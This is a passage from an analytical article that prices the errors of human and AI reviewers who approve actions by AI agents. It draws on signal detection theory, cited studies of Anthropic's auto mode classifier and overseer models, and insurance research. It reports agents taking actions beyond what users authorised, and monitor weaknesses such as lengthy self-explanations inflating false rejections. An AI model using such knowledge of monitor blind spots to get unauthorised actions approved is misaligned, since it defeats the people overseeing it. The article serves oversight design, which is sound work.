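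Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Eye movements were also unreliable. Across all participants, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect, but the pattern reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with that person's own failures. Confidence was unreliable too, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses.

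Time spent on the task was a better guide to whether people resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so it may be as much a result of detection as a cause. But people who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. A platform that treated pauses in typing as lapses in attention would therefore sometimes interrupt the most careful reviewers.

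Another approach is to estimate load from the reviewer's surroundings. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a system for submarine crews who must review AI-generated security alerts. It would rate the load as high when, for example, the submarine is tracking more than 15 vessels or has manoeuvred three times in an hour. Under high load, the system would withhold minor alerts from the operator. When outside communications were open and an intrusion was more likely, it would send more alerts for review.

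An approval platform could do something similar with the number of agents waiting or the number of projects the reviewer has open. But Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested their hypothesis that these measurements are linked to review performance. To price errors this way, an organisation would first have to show that reviewers detect a smaller share of seeded items when their estimated load is high.

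Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors and ordering a break, rotation or retraining when a reviewer misses one. A single miss is too little evidence for that, because a reviewer who catches 77% of harmful actions is only 1.4 times as likely to miss a given one as a reviewer who catches 84%. The researchers also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully, for instance by waiting 30 seconds before clicking "approve" without reading anything.

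### Whether an automated reviewer has a flat error price

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and auto mode's detection rate stayed flat in Anthropic's study. The expected loss from its errors could still change during a session if its false-alarm rate changed, and Anthropic has not published that rate for different points in a session. The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested caught nearly every error throughout, but they rejected more correct work when the assistant described its checking at length.

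The table applies the running example's losses to error rates from three sources. It leaves out computing costs:

| Automated reviewer and test | H | F | Error price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 8.5% | $1.74 |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% | $3.42 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 29.7% | 31.9% | $15.64 |
| Five overseers, no account of checking (Chen and colleagues) | 98.6% | 39% | $2.21 |
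| Five overseers, detailed account (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 60% | $2.97 |

The first two rows come from tests that Anthropic described in March. A quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. With so few actions in the second set, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which corresponds to an error price between about $1.90 and $6.

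Adding the second stage raises d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 but also moves c from −0.07 to 0.85. At the losses in the example, the better discrimination doesn't make up for the extra reluctance to block, so the first stage alone would have a lower expected loss. Using both stages gives the lower expected loss when fewer than about one action in 500 is harmful, which may well be true of ordinary coding. The agent can usually recover from a false alarm by trying another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, that would happen within about 235 sound actions.

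Error rates also depend on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent could change. On the 160 actions that its classifier evaluated, auto mode blocked sound actions slightly more often than harmful ones, so d′ was about zero. More than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without checking. Including those edits, it missed 81% of the harmful actions. This was a stress test of the March version, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. In later tests with attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, the changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

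Models also respond differently to the same material. As the assistant's account of its checking grew longer, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct work to 96%. At the higher rate, false alarms alone would cost $4.75 per action in the running example, almost as much as rejecting every action without looking. The two Claude models that Chen and colleagues tested changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and those increases were not statistically significant. The tasks were restaurant recommendations, and the evidence of each error was always visible, so the results don't show what would happen with well-hidden harm.

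The worst model, Qwen3-Next, was about as confident when it made mistakes as when it was right. It reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work, and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

Auto mode avoids part of this problem by design. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Its characteristic mistake is still to identify an action as dangerous but wrongly classify it as one the user has consented to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Rest wouldn't fix this mistake, which can recur whenever a similar request comes up.

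The cost of an automated reviewer's errors therefore varies less over a shift than the cost of a person's, but it can jump when the model, the evidence or the kind of work changes. An organisation needs seeded items for both kinds of reviewer. It should spread a person's items across the day and a model's across the kinds of action the model will review.

Organisations can also have people check everything auto mode allows. In Anthropic's study, people blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. In the running example, reviewers like these would prevent $0.11 of harm per action, but their time would cost $0.50. Reviewers who performed as well as those in Yan's study, and whose mistakes were independent of auto mode's, would prevent about $1.31 of harm per action and cost $0.79 in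 time and false alarms.

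## Whether losses and base rates are known well enough to set a price

All prices in the running example assume that one action in a hundred is harmful and that a miss costs $2,000, and both numbers are invented. Their product, p × L_M, is $20, the average harm from an unreviewed action. For the neutral reviewer, misses make up $3.17 of the $4.46 cost per action, and this part is proportional to p × L_M. Time and false alarms account for the other $1.29. Multiplying either invented number by ten would therefore raise the price to about $33, and dividing either by ten would lower it to about $1.60.

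Researchers often have to guess these numbers too. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies when an automatic warning system for salmon rivers should ask an expert. It assumes that missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, a ratio it describes as illustrative. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* also assumes its 50-to-1 cost ratio, and a less extreme ratio would have weakened the case for escalating almost everything.

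### When review pays

Review is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost in time and false alarms:

p × H × L_M > (1 − p) × F × L_F + wage × time

Review by the neutral reviewer is worth its cost when p is above about 0.08%, or one harmful action in 1,300. At that rate, unreviewed actions cause about $1.54 of harm on average. The example assumes $20, so that guess could be 13 times too high before review cost more than it saved. A reviewer who always used the cheapest cut-off would break even when p is about 0.06%.

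Worse reviewers break even only when dangerous commands are more common. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they wrongly rejected 3% of safe ones, they would break even when about 0.24% of all commands were dangerous. After 50 prompts, they caught only 5% of dangerous commands, which would raise the break-even rate to 0.65%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for deciding when a person should check a figure that software has read from a document. If q is the chance that the figure is correct, L is the loss from an error and r_H is the chance that it is still wrong after review, a check pays when:

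q < 1 − r_H − (cost of review) / L

At an approval gate, 1 − q equals p, and the r_H left by misses is p × (1 − H). Substituting these gives the break-even rule without false alarms. Leaving out false alarms would lower the threshold in the example from 0.08% to 0.03%. Lonkar notes that the rule may need to account for errors that reviewers introduce.

Measuring r_H once and treating it as fixed would also be a mistake, because a reviewer has less harm to miss when harm is rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the neutral reviewer leaves harm in 0.16% of actions. Using that figure at every base rate would put the threshold at 0.18%, which is too high.

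Yu and colleagues include both kinds of reviewer error, but they assume that the reviewer is equally accurate on dangerous and safe days. Their experiment also shows that a low threshold is hard to apply to individual cases, because the risk estimates must be accurate near the threshold as well as correctly ranked. With a perfect reviewer, the system should send a day it considers safe to the expert if the chance of error is above 1%. A model trained to estimate that chance ranked errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did. But using the model sent 44% of days to the expert, compared with 31% using the system's confidence, and raised the total loss from the equivalent of 0.416 reviews per day to 0.567.

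### One session under four views

The next table follows one session that starts at $4.46 per action under each of the four views. For the view that volume sets the price, an overloaded reviewer is assumed to be approving 30% of actions unexamined by the end. The averages are calculated with d′, c, the share of unexamined actions or the false-alarm rate changing linearly over the session. The last two columns show the results with L_M divided by ten and multiplied by ten. Changing p by the same factors instead would give nearly the same figures.

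| Change by the end of the session | Cost at the end | Average if p × L_M is $20 | Average if it is $2 | Average if it is $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ falls to 1.6 | $5.79 | $5.10 | $1.78 | $38.30 |
| c rises to 0.5 | $7.00 | $5.61 | $1.49 | $46.83 |
| 30% of actions go unexamined | $9.27 | $6.86 | $1.74 | $58.14 |
| False alarms fall by 30%, detection holds | $4.22 | $4.34 | $1.48 | $32.90 |
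| No review | $20.00 | $20.00 | $2.00 | $200.00 |

When unreviewed harm is $20, the highest average cost is 1.6 times the lowest. A tenfold error in p or L_M makes a much larger difference, so an organisation that wants to know the price should estimate p and L_M first. The sizes of the four changes are also assumptions, and a reviewer who stopped looking would cost far more than any row here shows.

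The amount of harm also affects which change is most expensive. At $2, growing reluctance to reject lowers the average cost to $1.49, compared with $1.60 for a constantly neutral reviewer, because most of the neutral reviewer's error price comes from false alarms. A loss of discrimination, which increases both kinds of error, becomes the most expensive change.

### Which decisions survive a tenfold error

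A manager may be able to make good decisions without knowing the price exactly. The next table recalculates decisions from earlier in the example:

| Decision | p × L_M = $2 | p × L_M = $20 | p × L_M = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time between breaks, if d′ falls slowly over eight hours | 114 minutes | 60 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Actions to review, if full volume lowers d′ to 1.6 | Riskier half | Riskier half | Riskier half |
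| Actions to review, if volume has no effect | Riskier half | All | All |
| Seeding to bring a reluctant reviewer (c = 1) to neutral | Loses $0.72 per action | Saves $5.42 | Saves $67 |
| Whether to drop review | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |

A manager can set the session length fairly safely without knowing the harm precisely. If d′ falls slowly and a break restores it, scheduling a break every hour loses only $0.29 per action compared with the best schedule when harm is ten times higher than expected, and $0.02 when it is ten times lower. If reviewers don't get worse at all, the breaks are a waste at every level of harm.

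The escalation rate depends more on how volume affects the reviewer. If a full queue lowers d′ to 1.6, reviewing only the riskier half is cheaper in all three columns. If it doesn't, the choice depends on the amount of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another case in which the amount of harm matters. There, unreviewed mistakes lead to further mistakes, so the cost per action is:

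r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, h is the harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how mistakes spread. The cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions when h is about a third of r, and almost all of them when h is 80% of r. In that range, misestimating the harm by less than a factor of three could reverse the policy.

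Seeding to change the reviewer's criterion is the least robust choice in the table. When unreviewed harm averages $2, moving a reluctant reviewer to neutral saves about a cent per action, while the seeding costs $0.73. The lighter seeding described earlier for measurement is easier to justify because it costs about $0.06 per action.

Review is still worthwhile if either p or L_M is ten times too high, but not both. If both are, the average harm is only $0.20, less than the cost of even a perfect reviewer's time. If the estimates are instead too low and the average harm is $200, rejecting every action unseen would cost $4.95, compared with $33 for the neutral reviewer. An organisation facing that much harm should probably stop the agent from taking such actions, unless blocking them all would cost much more than $5 each.

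*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the same approach to compare ways of checking US food-aid payments before they go out. One method chose cases by their predicted risk of error, and another combined those predictions with AI flags showing reviewers what to check. In the simulation, choosing by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method to bring a state's error rate below a legal threshold. The combined method remained cheaper in most states under every variation of nine groups of assumptions. But the number of states and other jurisdictions that could reach the threshold with AI flags alone ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

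A comparison between policies can be reliable even when the forecasts for each policy aren't. But Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. In the running example, that method would miss the case for dropping review, which appears only when the estimates of p and L_M are both far too high.

### Estimating the base rate and the loss

Incident records contain only the harm that somebody noticed, and they rarely include the number of actions that went well. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that most of the risk from AI agents is in existing insurance policies but has not been priced. They recommend a shared incident database, but warn that loss data will go out of date quickly because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months.

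Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that there is not yet a history of settled insurance claims for AI agents. They instead estimate the loss from each task using the actions in the agent's log, the value of the assets at risk and the terms of the insurance. In a simulated set of customers, this reduced average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A single price had overcharged customers with little at risk by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. But the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses, so the result shows why customers need different prices but not that the dollar figures are right.

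An approval gate should likewise use a different L_M for deleting a test file than for deleting a production database. Estimating p from a log is harder. On 5,000 real coding runs, Xu and colleagues' risk score had an area under the curve of 0.637, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5.

If nobody can justify a dollar figure for each action, a severity scale is a reasonable first step. On Anthropic's scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An organisation could estimate the cost of a few such examples and place other actions between them.

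Audits of random samples give a better estimate of p. In the food-aid programme that Chohlas-Wood studied, state administrators draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors then re-examine the files, interview people again and calculate what each household should have received. The audits show how often errors occur and how large they are.

A review team could audit completed actions in the same way. If it examined 1,000 and found 10 harmful ones, the 95% interval for p would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the neutral reviewer's price would be between about $2.80 and $7.10. The sample must include actions the reviewer rejected. Only about 0.19% of approved actions would be harmful, because the reviewer has already rejected most of the harmful ones.

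Finding no harm doesn't show that p is zero. Lonkar gives the highest rate that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with n independent checks that found nothing:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a team checks n actions and finds no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the base rate of bad actions, is roughly 3/n. The team needs about 2,995 clean actions to show that p is below 0.1%. It needs about 3,900 to show that p is below the neutral reviewer's break-even point, or 39,000 if a miss costs $20,000. It needs more if the actions are similar, since a thousand runs of the same script provide little more evidence than one.

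OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that a clean record doesn't rule out a meaningful expected loss. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months, and none triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. With ten million runs, the upper bound is about one top-level alert in 3.3 million. If such an event would cost $10 million, that bound still allows an expected loss of $3 per run. The bound applies to alerts, so if the monitor catches only half of the serious cases, the bound on serious cases is twice as high.

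When there are too few records, the remaining option is to ask experts. Each expert should give a low, middle and high value for p and L_M separately, preferably before hearing anyone else's. Suppose the middle values are 1% and $2,000, and the experts are 90% sure each is right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for p × L_M is about $4 to $95. The whole range is above the $1.54 break-even point, so review pays even though the price is very uncertain.

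The average of that range is about $31, which is above the middle value of $20 because the high values are further from $20 in dollars than the low values are. Using the middle values would therefore give a price of $4.46, when the expected price is about $6.20.

Experts may also disagree because mistakes would cause them different losses. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses signal detection theory to study when regulators should block AI products, and expects interest groups to contest every input. Kaivanto also argues that nobody can identify the losses from mistakes by general-purpose AI, because its uses are open-ended. The calculation works better for a specific application. Xu and colleagues similarly think insurance is feasible only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. An organisation can therefore make its price more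 reliable by restricting what the agent may do.

### Setting a limit on one kind of error

Scurich and colleagues point out that fixing either error rate, as with the earlier limit of missing no more than 10% of harmful actions, removes the need to explicitly compare the losses from the two kinds of error.

The comparison is still there, however. Any cut-off is cheapest for some ratio of losses, and rearranging the formula for the cheapest cut-off shows which:

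L_M / L_F = (1 − p) / [p × exp(c × d′)]

In the running example, a limit of 10% on misses sets the cut-off c at −0.28. That cut-off is cheapest if a miss costs about 174 times as much as a false alarm, or $870. A 1% limit implies that a miss costs about $7,000. If harmful actions became ten times rarer but each did the same harm, keeping the 10% limit would raise the implied cost of a miss from $870 to about $8,800.

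A limit on false alarms has the same problem. Kaivanto criticises the scientific convention of fixing the false-positive rate at 5% regardless of the consequences. At an approval gate with a d′ of 2, a 5% limit would imply that a miss costs only $136.

Meeting a limit on misses also produces more false alarms as discrimination (d′) falls. A reviewer who must catch 90% of harmful actions wrongly rejects 24% of sound ones when d′ is 2 and 37% when it is 1.6. The miss rate stays at 10%, so the organisation will not see the decline unless it also tracks false alarms.

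Lonkar gives a good argument for limits anyway. In any weighted average, strong results on minor items can hide a complete failure on a critical one, so he recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error. A system passes only if the upper confidence bound on each of these error rates is below its limit, and nobody may relax a limit after seeing the results. An approval team could set such limits for irreversible actions and use expected loss for the rest. It should still calculate the loss ratio that each limit implies and check whether that ratio is believable.

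### Losses that an average hides

The example treats every miss as costing $2,000. The average would be the same if 999 of every 1,000 misses cost $100 and the other cost $1.9 million. The neutral reviewer misses about 1.5 harmful actions per shift, so a year of 250 shifts has about a two-in-three chance of passing without a large loss. The records would then show an average loss of $100 per miss, making p × L_M only $1, which is below the break-even point. An organisation relying on its own records would conclude that it should drop review.

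*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that the expected loss can be small even when a severe outcome is possible. One way to account for this is to use expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%. Xu and colleagues add a multiple of it to the expected loss when setting insurance premiums. On 1,000 real coding runs, they estimate that intervening when the prevented loss exceeded the cost of intervention would reduce expected shortfall by 72%. Insurance alone would only transfer those losses to someone else.

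Even expected shortfall can understate a disaster. In the example, the worst 5% of a thousand misses contains one loss of $1.9 million and 49 of $100, for an average of about $38,000. The calculation also requires the probability of the largest losses, which a short record can't show. *R-BED* recommends such measures only when the distribution of losses is defensible. Otherwise an organisation should describe specific severe scenarios and bound their cost. Past records may also understate future severity, since Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious.

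Shared mistakes can raise both the average and the worst case. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 16% of harmful actions and either can reject. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss an action is:

(1 − H)² + ρ × H × (1 − H)

If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both miss 2.5%, which costs $0.50 per action in the running example. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 6.5%, or $1.30 per action. Even a weak correlation can matter when one reviewer is poor. In Anthropic's study, the correlation between people's misses and auto mode's was only about 0.09, but it more than halved the share of auto mode's misses that people caught.

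Mistakes on different actions can also happen together, for example when a model that many organisations use develops a fault. This makes very large total losses more likely but doesn't change the expected total, because expected losses add up whether or not they are independent. If a thousand organisations each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000, the expected total is $1 million a year. With independent losses, about ten organisations are affected in a typical year, whereas with one shared fault there are no losses in most years and a $100 million loss about once a century.

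Insurers normally rely on such losses averaging out. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared fault occurs with probability q, the variance of the average loss across a large number of customers approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

S and I are the expected losses per customer with and without the fault. Adding more customers can't reduce the variance below this level. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that failures of a shared model are hard to insure because every customer would claim at once and a premium covering the worst case would be more than customers would pay. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. An organisation should therefore limit how much damage its agents could do if they all failed on the same day, even when the expected cost per action is low.
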